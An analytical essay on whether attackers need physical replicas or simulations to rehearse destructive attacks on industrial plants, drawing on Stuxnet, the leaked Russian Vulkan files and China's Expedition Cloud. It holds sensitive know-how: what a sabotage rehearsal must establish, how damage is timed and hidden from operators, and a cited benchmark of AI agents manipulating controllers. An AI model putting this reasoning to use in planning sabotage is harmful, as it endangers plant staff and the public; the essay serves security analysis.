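# Do attackers need physical replicas to prepare destructive attacks on industrial plants, and could simulation replace them?

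## What a rehearsal has to establish

An industrial control system is the computers, networks and instruments that run a plant such as a power station, refinery or waterworks. Someone who breaks into the system can steal information, halt production or try to damage the machinery. Attacks that destroy equipment are rare. The best known is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 after it had wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran. Its developers reportedly tested it on real centrifuges first.

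A rehearsal is a trial of an attack, or part of one, before it is used on the target. A replica is real equipment assembled to behave like the target, from one controller on a desk to a working process. In the advisory *Control System Defense: Know the Opponent* (2022), NSA and CISA, the US agencies for signals intelligence and for critical infrastructure security, warn that attackers may buy systems similar to the target's and set them up as mock-ups for practice. In *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, a stage-by-stage description of such attacks, Assante and Lee (2015) go further and argue that an attack will have no reliable effect unless it is tested on similar or identically configured systems.

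Both texts rely on the word "similar", which could mean the same model of controller, the same piping, or bearings of the same age. It is also unclear whether the replica has to be physical. If a simulation would do, and an AI model could write it, preparation might become much cheaper and harder to notice.

### How a plant runs

A control system is built from control loops. In a water works, a sensor measures the level in a tank and sends the reading to a controller, an industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with a target value, the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, which might be a valve, a breaker or a motor. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures the change, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. Krotofil's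 *Industrial Control Systems* (2023), a white paper on the engineering behind physical attacks, notes that one plant may have thousands of measurements and loops.

Several times a second, the controller's program reads the inputs, works through its logic and writes the outputs. The logic includes interlocks, which are rules that forbid harmful combinations, such as running a pump when no liquid is flowing through it. Operators monitor the process on screens in a control room. An alarm system alerts them to deviations, and they can change set points or operate equipment by hand.

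Instruments and their settings determine what gets into a plant's historian, the long-term database of sensor readings, commands and alarms that anyone studying the plant from a distance would naturally use. Krotofil describes two identical nuclear plants. One reported vibration from its coolant flow and ran at reduced load. The other reported none, ran at full power, and ended up with significant vibration damage to its fuel system. Both plants had been vibrating, but at the second, somebody had changed a filter on a recorder, and the filter removed the vibration's frequency as noise.

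Protection systems are separate from ordinary control systems and stop or relieve a process before it does damage. Where people are at risk, they are called safety systems. NIST lists interference with equipment protection separately from interference with safety systems because the first endangers expensive machinery and the second endangers lives. The usual electronic protection is a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Some protection contains no computer, such as a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens when the pressure overcomes the spring, regardless of what a controller commands. Krotofil points out that such mechanical layers remain in place after an intruder gets through the network defences.

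### A tank in one equation

A process model is a set of equations, or a piece of code, that predicts how a physical process responds to commands and disturbances. Take an open water tank with a floor area A of 2 m². Water flows in at a rate q and drains through a hole in the bottom. Deeper water pushes harder, so the outflow grows with the square root of the level h:

A dh/dt = q − c√h

The left side is the rate at which the volume of water in the tank changes, and the right side is inflow minus outflow. The constant c describes the drain. The level stops changing when outflow equals inflow. If c is 0.01, with the level in metres and flows in cubic metres per second, and the inflow q is 0.02 m³/s (20 litres a second), this happens when √h = 0.02/0.01 = 2, so the tank settles at 4 m.

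Control engineers often summarise such behaviour with three numbers, which Krotofil sets out. The gain is how far the process eventually moves for a given change in input. The dead time is how long it takes to begin moving, and the time constant is how fast it moves once it has begun. For the tank at 4 m, one extra litre a second raises the settled level by 0.41 m. The dead time is zero. The time constant is 2A√h/c = 800 seconds, so about 13 minutes after a small change in inflow, the level has moved a little under two thirds of the way to its new value.

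If the tank has a rim at 5 m, the equation stays the same because it doesn't include the rim. With an inflow of 0.025 m³/s, it gives a settled level of 6.25 m. In the real tank, the water would reach the rim after about nine minutes and stay there, with 2.6 litres a second running over the side. The model can be perfect up to that moment, and years of recordings from levels below 5 m would reveal no fault in it.

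In professional software, too, someone has to write in a tank's rim as a separate rule. The Modelica Association's *OpenTank*, a ready-made tank from the standard library of the modelling language Modelica, is based on the assumption that no liquid leaves through the open top. The user has to enter a height, and the simulation stops with an error if the level rises above it. The error only indicates that the model no longer applies. Working out how much water ends up on the floor, and what it does to a pump standing there, would take further modelling.

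Fidelity, how closely a model's predictions match the real process, therefore depends on what the model is used to predict. The bare equation may have very high fidelity for the level on an ordinary day but none for a spill.

### Halting a process and damaging a machine

Forcing a plant to stop is comparatively easy, partly because designers work hard to ensure that plants shut down when something goes wrong. An attacker who only upsets the process may trigger the protection system, which halts production without damaging anything. Assante and Lee rate a simple denial of service, which blocks a control system from working, as "significantly easier" than manipulating the process in a planned way.

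Causing damage takes another kind of knowledge because, as Krotofil puts it, "breaking into a system is not the same as breaking a system." An intruder can switch on a large boiler by flipping one bit, for instance, but may then have to wait hours before its contents are hot. The attacker has to know which states of the process harm which equipment, how long the process takes to reach them, and what could prevent the damage. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi coined the term "process comprehension" for this understanding in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (2017). On a small testbed with controllers, operator screens and a historian, they found that no single device gave a complete picture, and that working out how the pieces of information related to the physical process was among the most time-consuming tasks. NIST similarly tells defenders that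 control system specialists often have to consult specialists in the relevant physics to understand physical effects.

The line between stopping a process and damaging it is not always clear, since an abrupt stop does lasting harm to some processes. NSA and CISA also observe that limited effects may be enough for an attacker even where safety systems prevent a catastrophe. Still, how much an attacker has to rehearse depends on whether the goal is to stop the process or to damage it.

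### Five questions

An attacker who wants to damage equipment, and to be reasonably sure of it beforehand, needs answers to these questions:

1. Does the code run on the device?
2. How does the process respond?
3. Does the equipment break?
4. Do protection systems and operators intervene?
5. Do timing and concealment hold?

Whether code runs depends on the controller's make, model and software. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *PLCBench*, a test of AI agents on commercial controllers, that the same pump command may be a named symbol on one controller and a numbered register on another. An attacker who only wants to interrupt a process may not need to establish anything else firmly, though Assante and Lee think that even crude attempts to overload a system call for some testing. Showing that code runs proves little about its physical effect, because a controller can accept a command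 and then overwrite it on the next pass through its own logic. In 75 of Zhou and colleagues' 240 runs, the agents sustained the intended effect on a simulated process. In another 62, they changed a value linked to the process but got no further.

The response of a process is harder to predict than the tank example suggests, because control loops counteract changes. If a controller opens the tank's drain wider as the level rises, extra inflow may hardly change the level. In a real plant, the loops also affect one another, sometimes through connections that nobody intended. Krotofil adds that the further a process moves from its normal conditions, toward those that could cause damage, the less engineers know about how well its loops still work. Instruments designed for the normal range may also no longer measure the process properly.

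Whether equipment breaks depends on the particular machine and its history. In 2009 a turbine tore loose at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in Russia, and 75 people died. The turbine was two months short of the 30-year working life its maker had specified, and vibration had worn down the bolts that held it in place. A new turbine of the same design might have survived the same shock. So an attack tested on a replica with new parts can have a different result at an old plant, even when every part number matches.

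A rehearsal also has to establish whether the damage would occur before protection systems or operators could prevent it. A protection system acts at a set threshold, but operators' responses vary more. Krotofil cites a plant where an operator had to go through 28 screens to resolve one awkward alarm, while the process ran outside its limits for 32 minutes. *RISK* (Abbas, Wang and Xu, 2026), an auditing method for plant owners, shows that the process can already be past recovery when the alarm sounds, even if operators follow the right procedure. A rehearsal or a defender's test that stops at the alarm therefore doesn't establish whether the response would come in time.

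How long an attacker must conceal an attack depends on how long the damage takes. According to Krotofil, a chemical reactor takes minutes to burst, a motor takes hours to burn out and centrifuges take days to destroy. In one reactor accident, the vessel burst ten minutes after staff identified a cooling problem. Concealment hardly matters when damage is that fast, but it does when damage is slow, and deleting log files does not erase physical effects. Green and colleagues argue that any targeted attack without an instantaneous effect must keep operators from responding, and they list the historian (the database of process data) among the places where signs of trouble would show. The attacker has to hide the signs until the damage is done, from people who know how their plant normally looks and can walk out and listen to it.

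### From replica to simulation

Defensive researchers also have to choose between physical replicas and simulation, because a trial attack on a real plant could damage it. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (Conti, Donadel and Turrin, 2021) distinguishes physical testbeds, virtual testbeds, and hybrids that contain at least one real device, and describes a trade-off between fidelity and cost. *ICS-CTM2* (2022), a scheme for grading testbeds, also rates physical testbeds highest for fidelity and describes them as usually expensive and slow to develop. A slightly finer scale is useful for rehearsals, with four steps from wholly real to wholly simulated.

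A full replica is a working process with real machinery, controllers and protection. A single-device bench has one real item, usually a controller but possibly a motor or a breaker, without the process around it. In a hardware-in-the-loop setup, a real controller exchanges signals with a simulated process. A computer supplies the readings that sensors would send, takes the controller's commands, and calculates what the process would do next. Zhou and colleagues did this with four commercial controllers and simplified process models. *Architecture and Security of SCADA Systems* (2020), a review of control systems for widely spread equipment such as pipelines and power grids, says hardware-in-the-loop gives more realistic delays and communication patterns. A pure simulation contains no plant equipment, so any controller in it is also software, like the virtual controllers Abbas and colleagues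 ran their tests on.

The table gives what each means can answer in principle, assuming that its builders did their work well.

| Means | Does the code run? | How does the process respond? | Does the equipment break? | Do protection and operators intervene? | Do timing and concealment hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replica | Yes | Yes, as far as the replica matches the target | Yes, at the cost of the equipment and allowing for wear | Protection: yes, if the replica includes it. Operators: only with people playing them | Timing: yes. Concealment: only against the screens, alarms and people in the trial |
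| Single-device bench | Yes, for that device | No | Only for the device on the bench, under a realistic load | Only protection built into the device | Only the device's own timing |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Yes, for the connected controller | As well as the process model predicts | Only if the model includes a rule for failure | Real protection devices can be connected; the rest needs modelling or role play | Controller timing: yes. Process timing: as good as the model. Concealment: partly |
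| Pure simulation | No, unless software reproduces the device faithfully | As well as the process model predicts | Only if the model includes a rule for failure | Only as someone has modelled them | Process timing: as good as the model. Concealment: only against modelled checks |

A later option in this order can be more useful than an earlier one. An attacker can learn quite a lot about how a boiler responds from a decent simulation with no real hardware, but nothing about it from a real controller alone on a bench. Even a full replica is a weak guide to how operators will behave, because its builders can copy the control room but not the people who will be on shift at the target.

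An attacker can also test the code on one controller on a bench and simulate the process. A full replica is then worth its cost only if it answers questions this cheaper combination leaves open, most likely about what will break. A bench test can show that a motor burns out under a given load, but someone must already know what load the plant will put on it. A simulation can show the same only if someone has entered the motor's strength and wear.

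## The evidence that Stuxnet was tested on real centrifuges

Stuxnet's target was the enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at supersonic speed in a thin rotor, which slowly concentrates the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Iran piped its centrifuges together in groups of 164, called cascades. Its model, the IR-1, derives from a Dutch design that A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole in the 1970s. Khan later sold the machine, as the P-1, to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The IR-1 often broke even without sabotage. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the UN's nuclear inspectors for failure rates of up to ten percent a year.

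Stuxnet had two main versions. The earlier one, apparently active by late 2007, closed valves so that gas pressure built up in the centrifuges. The later one, released in June 2009, changed the rotors' speed. Press reports about testing are mostly about speed changes, while the best engineering argument for a replica is about pressure, so the two kinds of evidence overlap less than they seem to.

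### Dimona and Tennessee

The story of the test centrifuges became public in January 2011, in the New York Times article *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011). Unnamed intelligence and military experts told the paper that Israel had run centrifuges at Dimona, its nuclear weapons complex in the Negev desert, that were virtually identical to Iran's, and had tested the worm there over the previous two years. An American expert on nuclear intelligence said, "The reason the worm has been effective is that the Israelis tried it out."

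The article doesn't establish how or when Israel acquired the machines. The only named specialist it quotes on Dimona is Avner Cohen, who wrote a book about the Israeli bomb programme. His sources said that Israel had mastered the centrifuge with great difficulty, but on Israel and Stuxnet he told the paper, "I have no specific knowledge."

The American part of the account is better supported. After Libya gave up its nuclear programme in late 2003, its P-1s went to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. By early 2004, experts assembled by the CIA were calling for a secret plant where scientists could set up the machines and study their weaknesses. Broad and colleagues wrote only that the resulting plant may have played a part in testing Stuxnet. They also reported that Oak Ridge shipped some of its P-1s to Britain for joint trials, but the machines proved too crude and temperamental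 to spin properly. Evidently, an attacker who has the right model of machine can still be far from having a working replica.

*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, Sanger's June 2012 article adapted from the book *Confront and Conceal*, put the tests in the United States and did not mention Dimona. In this account, American officials borrowed some of the Libyan machines for what they called "destructive testing". They spread the work over several national laboratories so that even trusted nuclear staff would not guess its purpose. After several false starts, the malware made centrifuges speed up or slow down so abruptly that they tore themselves apart. Toward the end of George W. Bush's presidency, the rubble of one centrifuge was spread on the conference table in the White House Situation Room. The context makes clear that the machines were real, although Sanger calls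 the arrangement "a virtual replica of Natanz", which can sound like a computer simulation.

The journalist Kim Zetter, who wrote *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014), describes a more gradual start in an interview with Jack Rhysider for the podcast *Darknet Diaries*. She says researchers at Oak Ridge first studied the machines to estimate how quickly Iran could enrich uranium, and someone later wondered whether the machines could be sabotaged. She says only that "reports" have described work at Dimona.

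The dates are hard to reconcile. Zetter says Bush gave the go-ahead in 2006, after seeing that sabotage could succeed. Sanger places the rubble late in Bush's presidency, which ended in January 2009, and says the worm was declared ready for Natanz only after the rubble was shown. By then, the valve-closing version had probably been in use for some time. Perhaps Bush saw results more than once, or the rubble came from trials of the later version. Neither newspaper article says whether the test machines contained uranium gas or were connected into a full cascade.

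### What follows from the gas

Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist and one of the first people to decode Stuxnet, inferred the replica from different evidence. His *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) combines analysis of the code with photographs and television footage of Natanz. He argues that the malware was too complex for anyone to expect it to work without thorough testing. He adds that the tests must have used a complete, working IR-1 cascade with real uranium hexafluoride, because changes in pressure and speed have completely different effects on empty centrifuges.

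A spinning centrifuge rotor presses the gas inside it against its wall, and the load on the wall depends on the rotor's speed and the amount of gas. Closing the valves of an empty centrifuge shows nothing, because there is no gas to build up. Changing the speed strains an empty rotor, but less than a full one. At high enough pressure, the gas turns solid and can throw the rotor off balance. Albright and colleagues point out that a rotor can also break if it runs down with gas still inside.

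There is a strong case that testing the pressure attack required a whole cascade rather than one centrifuge filled with gas. When some machines are shut off, the gas goes to others, so the pressure in each one depends on what is happening elsewhere in the pipes. The case is weaker for the speed attack, because every centrifuge at Natanz had its own motor. A single machine with gas in it would have shown most of what a change of speed does to a rotor, and a cascade would mainly have added the reaction of the surrounding equipment.

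Langner did not see a test site and cites no witness or document for one. He infers that one existed from what the code does, how gas behaves in a rotor, and what the developers would have needed to be confident. Other engineers can check the first two, but the third is a judgement about how much risk the developers would accept, and parts of Langner's account suggest that they accepted a good deal. He calls the campaign an experiment with an unpredictable outcome, says that the slightest oversight could have left the pressure attack without any effect, and allows that it may have achieved nothing. Sanger also writes that the worm was ready to "test" on the real plant. If Natanz was partly a test site, the earlier trials may have been less complete than Langner believes.

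An attempt to predict Stuxnet's effects without a test cascade gives Langner's case some support. In *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), the Institute for Science and International Security, a private group in Washington, tried to calculate what the earlier version would have done. It used the security company Symantec's analysis of the code and theoretical estimates of the pressure inside a rotor. The calculation gave up to 30 or up to 54 broken centrifuges in a cascade of 164, depending on which other valves closed and which machines survived. The 54 were the machines whose valves stayed open. The other 110, two thirds of the cascade, would have been shut off with gas still circulating inside them. Operators normally leave a centrifuge in that state for only a few minutes, and the institute called this case "not well understood". It suspected that the gas would overheat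 and damage the machines, but it lacked the operating experience to check this, which a few trials on real machines could have provided.

### How much the witnesses add to one another

The press accounts are only partly independent of one another. Sanger co-wrote the 2011 article, so the two New York Times pieces share a reporter and quite possibly some informants. The officials who spoke to Sanger in 2012 were anonymous, and Langner thought they seemed keen to take credit. Later retellings often add no evidence. AFP's *Israel tested Stuxnet on Iran, with US help* (2011), for instance, repeated the unnamed American expert's words the day after the 2011 article and had no source of its own. Langner was also quoted in the 2011 article, but the argument from the code and the gas does not depend on either article.

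There is also reason to doubt the officials' technical details. They told Sanger that a programming error had let the worm escape from Natanz through an engineer's computer that had been connected to the centrifuges. Sanger told Michigan Public (2012) that reporters had originally had the direction of travel "backward", believing that intelligence officials released the worm outside to get it into the plant. Langner says the escape cannot have happened as described, because an infected controller does not contain the part of the malware that spreads. The worm's logs don't fit the story well either. *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from Zetter's 2014 book, says they show the June 2009 version starting at engineering firms outside the plant. If the people who briefed the president were wrong about this, they could also be wrong about what happened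 in a laboratory.

No government has confirmed the tests. When Sanger wrote, the United States had never admitted using a cyberweapon. But Idaho National Laboratory confirmed that it had worked with the manufacturer Siemens in 2008 on weaknesses in the kind of controller used at Natanz. Siemens called this routine security work, and the laboratory said it could not comment on its classified missions.

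The best-supported claim is that the United States held P-1 centrifuges and studied them. Americans probably also destroyed some of them in tests of the malware, given how specific Sanger's account is, though it depends on anonymous officials. The reports about Dimona are plausible but less well supported. Only Langner's inference supports the claim that the malware was tested on a complete cascade running on uranium gas, since no witness in these accounts describes such a test.

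### What happened to the centrifuges in Iran

The American expert attributed the worm's success to Israeli testing, but how well it worked is uncertain. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, over a tenth of the largest number it had installed. They consider Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but leave the question open. Poor manufacturing could also have caused the failures, although it would not explain why the machines took so long to break. They could not confirm that the plant used the kinds of motor drive that the malware looked for. Iran's output of enriched uranium even rose during the same months, though it stayed far below what the machines were designed to produce.

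A section of the code appeared to address 984 machines, and Broad and colleagues reported that inspectors in late 2009 found 984 out of service. In Zetter's figures, the number of centrifuges enriching uranium also fell by 984 between June and November, to 3,936. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because 984 is six cascades of 164. If Iran supplied or cut off gas to whole cascades at a time, any fall had to be a multiple of 164. Albright and colleagues also reported that these cascades were still under vacuum in November, and centrifuges under vacuum are usually spinning. Large-scale disconnection came later, with inspectors reporting in February 2010 that Iran had disconnected 11 cascades in the same part of the plant.

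Sanger's officials say the worm knocked out nearly 1,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010, about half a year after the losses in the inspectors' data. Internal US estimates put the delay to Iran's programme at 18 months to two years, but some experts inside and outside the government doubted this. Iran's president admitted to problems with a limited number of centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security notes that up to 20 percent of the machines crashed when the plant first started up, which is close to its own calculation, but it thinks incompetent operation could explain the figure as well as the earlier version of Stuxnet could. The damage at Natanz is therefore weak evidence of how thoroughly anyone had rehearsed the attack.

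### What the replica could answer

Stuxnet's developers did not need a centrifuge to check whether the code ran, which is the first of the five questions a rehearsal has to answer. Langner's small company ran Stuxnet on a rack of Siemens controllers.

The attackers needed centrifuges mainly to find out how the process would respond and what would break. A cascade would have been most useful for studying the response to the pressure attack. The rubble in the Situation Room showed that at least one P-1 had broken, but outsiders learned a surprising amount about breakage through calculation alone. Albright and colleagues found that the top speed in the malware's code was very close to the limit of what the rotor's aluminium could withstand. They could not tell whether the motors would reach that speed before the attack ended. Testing one machine with its own motor and drive could have shown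 whether they would. The test machines were still only stand-ins for Iran's, which Iran had largely built itself and often ran below their nominal speed to reduce breakage.

The centrifuges' protection system was harder to copy. Because its centrifuges failed so often, Iran had added an elaborate system that shut off a vibrating machine and released excess pressure from the stage around it. The original European design had nothing like it, according to Langner, and Pakistan's version probably did not have the pressure release. Machines from Libya were therefore unlikely to come with a copy, and the developers would have had to reconstruct it from intelligence about Natanz. Albright and colleagues did not have such intelligence and could not say whether independent safety systems would have emptied the centrifuges in time to save them. Even a perfect replica could go out of date, because Iran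 changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades over the years. Langner says these changes would have made the pressure attack useless.

Nothing suggests that the tests predicted how the staff at Natanz would react. Officials told Sanger that when a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 to search for sabotage, which one official called an overreaction.

### Damage disguised as wear

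How precise the rehearsal had to be depended on what the damage was supposed to look like. Langner argues that the pressure attack could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but that Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. He also doubts that mass destruction would have delayed Iran for longer, because it had thousands of spare machines. The developers seem instead to have wanted rotors to wear out early, in some cases well after an attack had finished, so that Iran would blame its own equipment. Sanger's officials agree, and one says the failures were meant to make the Iranians feel stupid.

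An attacker who only wants a rotor to burst needs to know roughly where its limit lies and can then go well past it. Shortening the rotor's life without being detected is harder, because too little strain has no noticeable effect beyond the failures that happen every year anyway, and too much looks like sabotage. The developers would have had to know how damage builds up in a badly made rotor under the weight of the gas, and how much one machine differs from the next. They could have learned much more about this by running real machines until they failed than by looking up the strength of aluminium in a handbook, and "destructive testing" would be a natural name for such work.

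Langner estimates that hiding the attack took well over half of the development cost, so an attacker who did not mind being noticed might have needed much less rehearsal. But disguise can't account for all of the testing. The trials Sanger describes involved changes of speed, which was the method of the later, cruder version, and Langner believes that version's makers worried less about discovery. Apparently the developers wanted to see a centrifuge break even when secrecy mattered less to them. The rubble may also have helped persuade a sceptical president, who would perhaps have been less impressed by a calculation.

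### Attacks on ordinary plants

Langner thinks other attackers would need less preparation. Natanz was secret and one of a kind, whereas power stations and chemical plants use standard control systems from a handful of suppliers, sometimes with identical settings, so an engineer who knows one such plant knows a good deal about others. Langner adds that an attacker could aim a simpler attack at many similar sites and accept that it would fail at some of them. Such an attack would depend less on testing, which Langner identifies as the part of Stuxnet that most required a state's resources.

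This was a forecast, and Langner had no example of such an attack in 2013. On why nobody had yet tried one, he wrote, "We simply don't know." His argument is convincing for controllers and their software, which are much the same from plant to plant, but less so for the physical process they control, because piping and wear still differ. An attacker who wanted to destroy machinery at some of the sites would have to know what would break, though only well enough to expect some successes. Standardisation might even make a replica a better investment, since one test plant would serve for many targets.

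## Leaked documents about Russian and Chinese rehearsal platforms

Most of what is known about the Stuxnet tests comes from anonymous officials. The evidence for two later programmes, one Russian and one Chinese, comes from files leaked from the contractors. The files show in some detail what the customers wanted built, but no witness has described anyone using it.

A design document is strong evidence of intent, because customers rarely commission specifications for systems they don't want. It is weaker evidence that the contractor delivered a working system, and it can't show that anyone used the system to prepare an attack.

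### Scale models for the Russian military

NTC Vulkan is a Moscow computer company that worked for Russia's military and intelligence agencies. An anonymous whistleblower, angry about the invasion of Ukraine, gave thousands of pages of its documents to the journalist Hannes Munzinger, according to paper trail media's *Vulkan Files*. Dark Reading's *Vulkan Playbook Leak Exposes Russia's Plans for Worldwide Cyberwar* reports that the documents date from 2016 to 2020 and include project plans, software descriptions and internal emails. The journalists published the story in 2023 but released only a small selection of the files, with metadata changed or removed, so outsiders can check little of the material.

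The security company Mandiant analysed the files with the journalists. Security Affairs' *Leaked documents from Russian firm NTC Vulkan show Sandworm cyberwarfare arsenal* quotes Mandiant listing tools, training programmes and a platform for practising attacks, all under contract to the Russian Ministry of Defence. At least one contract was for Unit 74455 of Russian military intelligence, the hacking group known as Sandworm.

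Two of the projects, Krystal-2B and Amesit, involve industrial systems. Krystal-2B was a training platform from 2018 to 2020. SecurityWeek, summarising Mandiant, describes attack and defence exercises that combined strikes on transport and utilities with an information campaign. It says the platform "simulates attack scenarios", which could mean anything from a scripted exercise to a working process model. Amesit was mainly a system for monitoring and manipulating public opinion, but it also had a component for attacking infrastructure.

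*Dragos Analyzes Russian Programs Threatening Critical Civilian Infrastructure* (Woolf and Livingston, 2023), a brief from the industrial security company Dragos, describes software that would scan a network, identify the equipment on it and alert the operators to known vulnerabilities. Contractors were to test it on two physical models, one of a railway and one of a petrochemical plant, with typical sensors and actuators. The scale was between 1:70 and 1:87, the most common scale for model railways.

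The test plan defined success by physical effects on the models. In the railway model, trains would collide, a barrier would fail, and the heat and power plant would stop, cutting off electricity to everything on the stand. In the petrochemical model, a tank would overflow, raw materials would spill, and a pump would vibrate and give off smoke.

The designers therefore wanted to copy physical behaviour as well as a network. The models could show that a false command reached a switch or valve and made something move, but they could show much less about a real plant, because size changes how things behave. For example, the open water tank settles at a level of 4 m, with a time constant of 800 seconds. In an exact 1:87 copy, the water would be 4.6 cm deep. The areas of the floor and the drain hole both shrink by a factor of 87², so their ratio stays the same and the time constant shrinks only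 with the square root of the depth. The copy responds √87 times faster, or about 9.3 times, with a time constant of 86 seconds.

An engineer can easily correct for that. But the pressure at the bottom of the copy and the stress in its walls are both 87 times lower, so the small tank would be in no danger of bursting even if the original were close to bursting.

Woolf and Livingston don't say whether the smoke was to come from a part that had actually overheated or from a smoke generator like those in toy locomotives. With a generator, someone would have had to choose the temperature at which it switched on, and the test would only have shown that it switched on at that temperature.

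The list of mishaps resembles an acceptance test, which a contractor has to pass before the customer takes delivery. Woolf and Livingston say the test documents set out how to check each element of the design against the government's requirements. Colliding trains and a smoking pump are also easy for an official to see. The models were therefore for testing tools and, to some extent, for impressing officials. Rehearsing an attack on a particular target would have required a copy of that target, and the "typical" instruments suggest the models were more generic.

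Woolf and Livingston nevertheless doubt that the tools and platforms were only for testing or training. The documents give Ukraine as an example of an occupied territory, and the analysts think the designers expected to reach local networks there by taking control of an internet provider's equipment.

Woolf and Livingston had moderate confidence that the documents were legitimate. They did not have the government's original requirements, and they introduced the scale models with the words "assuming the contract was completed". Mandiant also believes the files are genuine but found no evidence of how or when the tools could be used, and SecurityWeek says it is unclear whether Vulkan ever built what the customer wanted. The documents' authenticity is better supported than the other claims, since five Western intelligence agencies confirmed it, according to TechSpot's *Leaked 'Vulkan Files'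 reveal Russia's cyberwarfare operations*.

Slowik interprets the documents more boldly in *Burrowing Through The Network*, a 2023 conference talk. He calls Vulkan's capabilities "lagging indicators", meaning that the activity in the documents has already taken place. He points to Russian malware that took over large numbers of routers, much as one would expect from someone with Vulkan's tools for scanning and controlling networks. This is a good argument about the network tools, but it doesn't make it more likely that anyone finished the model railway.

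Vulkan also held a training seminar for hackers that included taking over railways and power plants, Dark Reading reports. DomainTools' *University Leak Exposes Russia’s Military Cyber Training Pipeline* (2026) describes records from a department of about 250 students at Bauman Moscow State Technical University. The students practised attack and defence on cyber ranges, which are closed sets of computers for such exercises, and some joined Unit 74455, known as Sandworm, after graduating.

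### Expedition Cloud

CSET's *Downrange*, a survey by a research centre at Georgetown University, found that two of China's many cyber ranges train their users on industrial control systems. Around 2021, the Chinese company CyberPeace designed a more specialised platform, Expedition Cloud. According to Recorded Future News' *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure*, published in February 2026, attackers were to use it to practise on replicas of "the real network environments" of China's main opponents around the South China Sea and Indochina. These networks are in sectors including power, energy transmission, transport and smart homes.

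The specialist blog NetAskari first reported the story in *Critical strike*, going through the customer's brief page by page. The customer asks for a range with room for 300 users and a large library of templates for building targets. The targets are systems on virtual servers. The customer specifically names products from Cisco, Fortinet, WatchGuard and Juniper, which are known for routers, firewalls and other network equipment.

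Each exercise has two groups of attackers. A reconnaissance group maps the network, notes which services are exposed and looks for ways in. An attack group then uses the map to plan and carry out an operation. Recorded Future News says the files don't specify a role for defenders. However, NetAskari describes a diagram that lists contests between attackers and defenders among the platform's applications, along with individual training, team training and vulnerability research. The platform records network traffic, system activity and the operators' decisions throughout, so analysts can later replay the whole operation or compare teams and attempts. The designers valued these logs more than any skills the operators gained.

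The files came to light by accident on an unsecured server that seems to have collected them from a developer's malware-infected computer, along with private files of the developer and his wife. Independent experts consulted by Recorded Future News had high confidence that the files were authentic because of the volume, complexity and variety of the technical material. Its article quotes several specialists by name but doesn't attribute this verdict to any of them. CyberPeace did not respond to questions.

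The files include software patches, debugging work and developers' reports, so they are better evidence than the Vulkan files that somebody was building the system. NetAskari also found that some internet addresses in the documents still led to running machines in China, though this doesn't show what the machines were for.

Recorded Future News says the documents don't identify the state authority that ordered the platform. Its experts considered units of the army, the police and the security service, or several customers at once. NetAskari names the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, partly because of a contact list for one of the ministry's research departments and an internet address that once belonged to a police domain in Sichuan province. The brief is a photograph of a paper document with no letterhead or signature. The ministry is a reasonable guess, but CyberPeace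 could have sold the same platform to others.

The files don't specify any missions or describe particular hacking tools in operational detail. The attackers' computers appear as interchangeable "weapon images", ready-made virtual machines whose contents the customer could choose. So although the specification calls for copies of real networks, outsiders cannot identify any power station or railway that the attackers rehearsed against.

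China's government denies engaging in such activity. When Britain accused Chinese companies of facilitating attacks on critical infrastructure, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Beijing "stands against hacking and fights such activities in accordance with the law." Guo was not speaking about Expedition Cloud, and the Chinese embassy in London did not answer questions about the files. A design for a practice range doesn't prove that an attack took place, but a state interested only in defence would have more reason to copy its own networks than its neighbours'.

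Allar Vallaots, chief operating officer of an Estonian cyber range used in a NATO exercise, thinks the users are "rehearsing here more than training". The strict separation between the platform's internal systems and the simulated outside world suggests to him that they bring classified tools. But trainees may use classified tools too. The templates are better evidence of rehearsal, because people can learn to break into networks without copying a neighbouring country's. The brief also specifies hidden communication lines to keep attacks from being traced. These seem excessive for exercises on one's own servers, so the customer may also have had live operations in mind.

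### Copying a network and copying a process

A network consists largely of software and settings, which makes it fairly easy to copy. A virtual router can run the same software and configuration as a real one, and will then handle most messages the same way. If an exercise wrecks it, technicians can restore a saved version and start again within minutes. An intruder who maps a network also collects much of what is needed to copy it.

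A physical process has no such files, so someone has to build a replica or model it. Much of the necessary information, such as the thickness of a pipe wall or the wear on a bearing, may not be stored anywhere on the network.

The main benefit of copying a network is speed. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, says hackers can map a network, leave, and come back with operators who have already practised moving through a replica. "And that reduces your time on target," Cary told Recorded Future News. Defenders would have less time to notice the intruders. Cary bases this on a 2018 paper by the Chinese academic Li Jianhua and gives no figure for the time saved. The advantage would shrink if the owner changed the network between visits.

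On present evidence, Expedition Cloud would shorten the time an attacker spends in a network but reveal little about damage to equipment. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, told Recorded Future News that the platform is "mimicking critical infrastructure", but the two reports describe it copying networks and give no details about pressures, temperatures or machinery. A template could in principle include a simulated controller with a process model behind it, so the platform may be capable of more than its known design shows.

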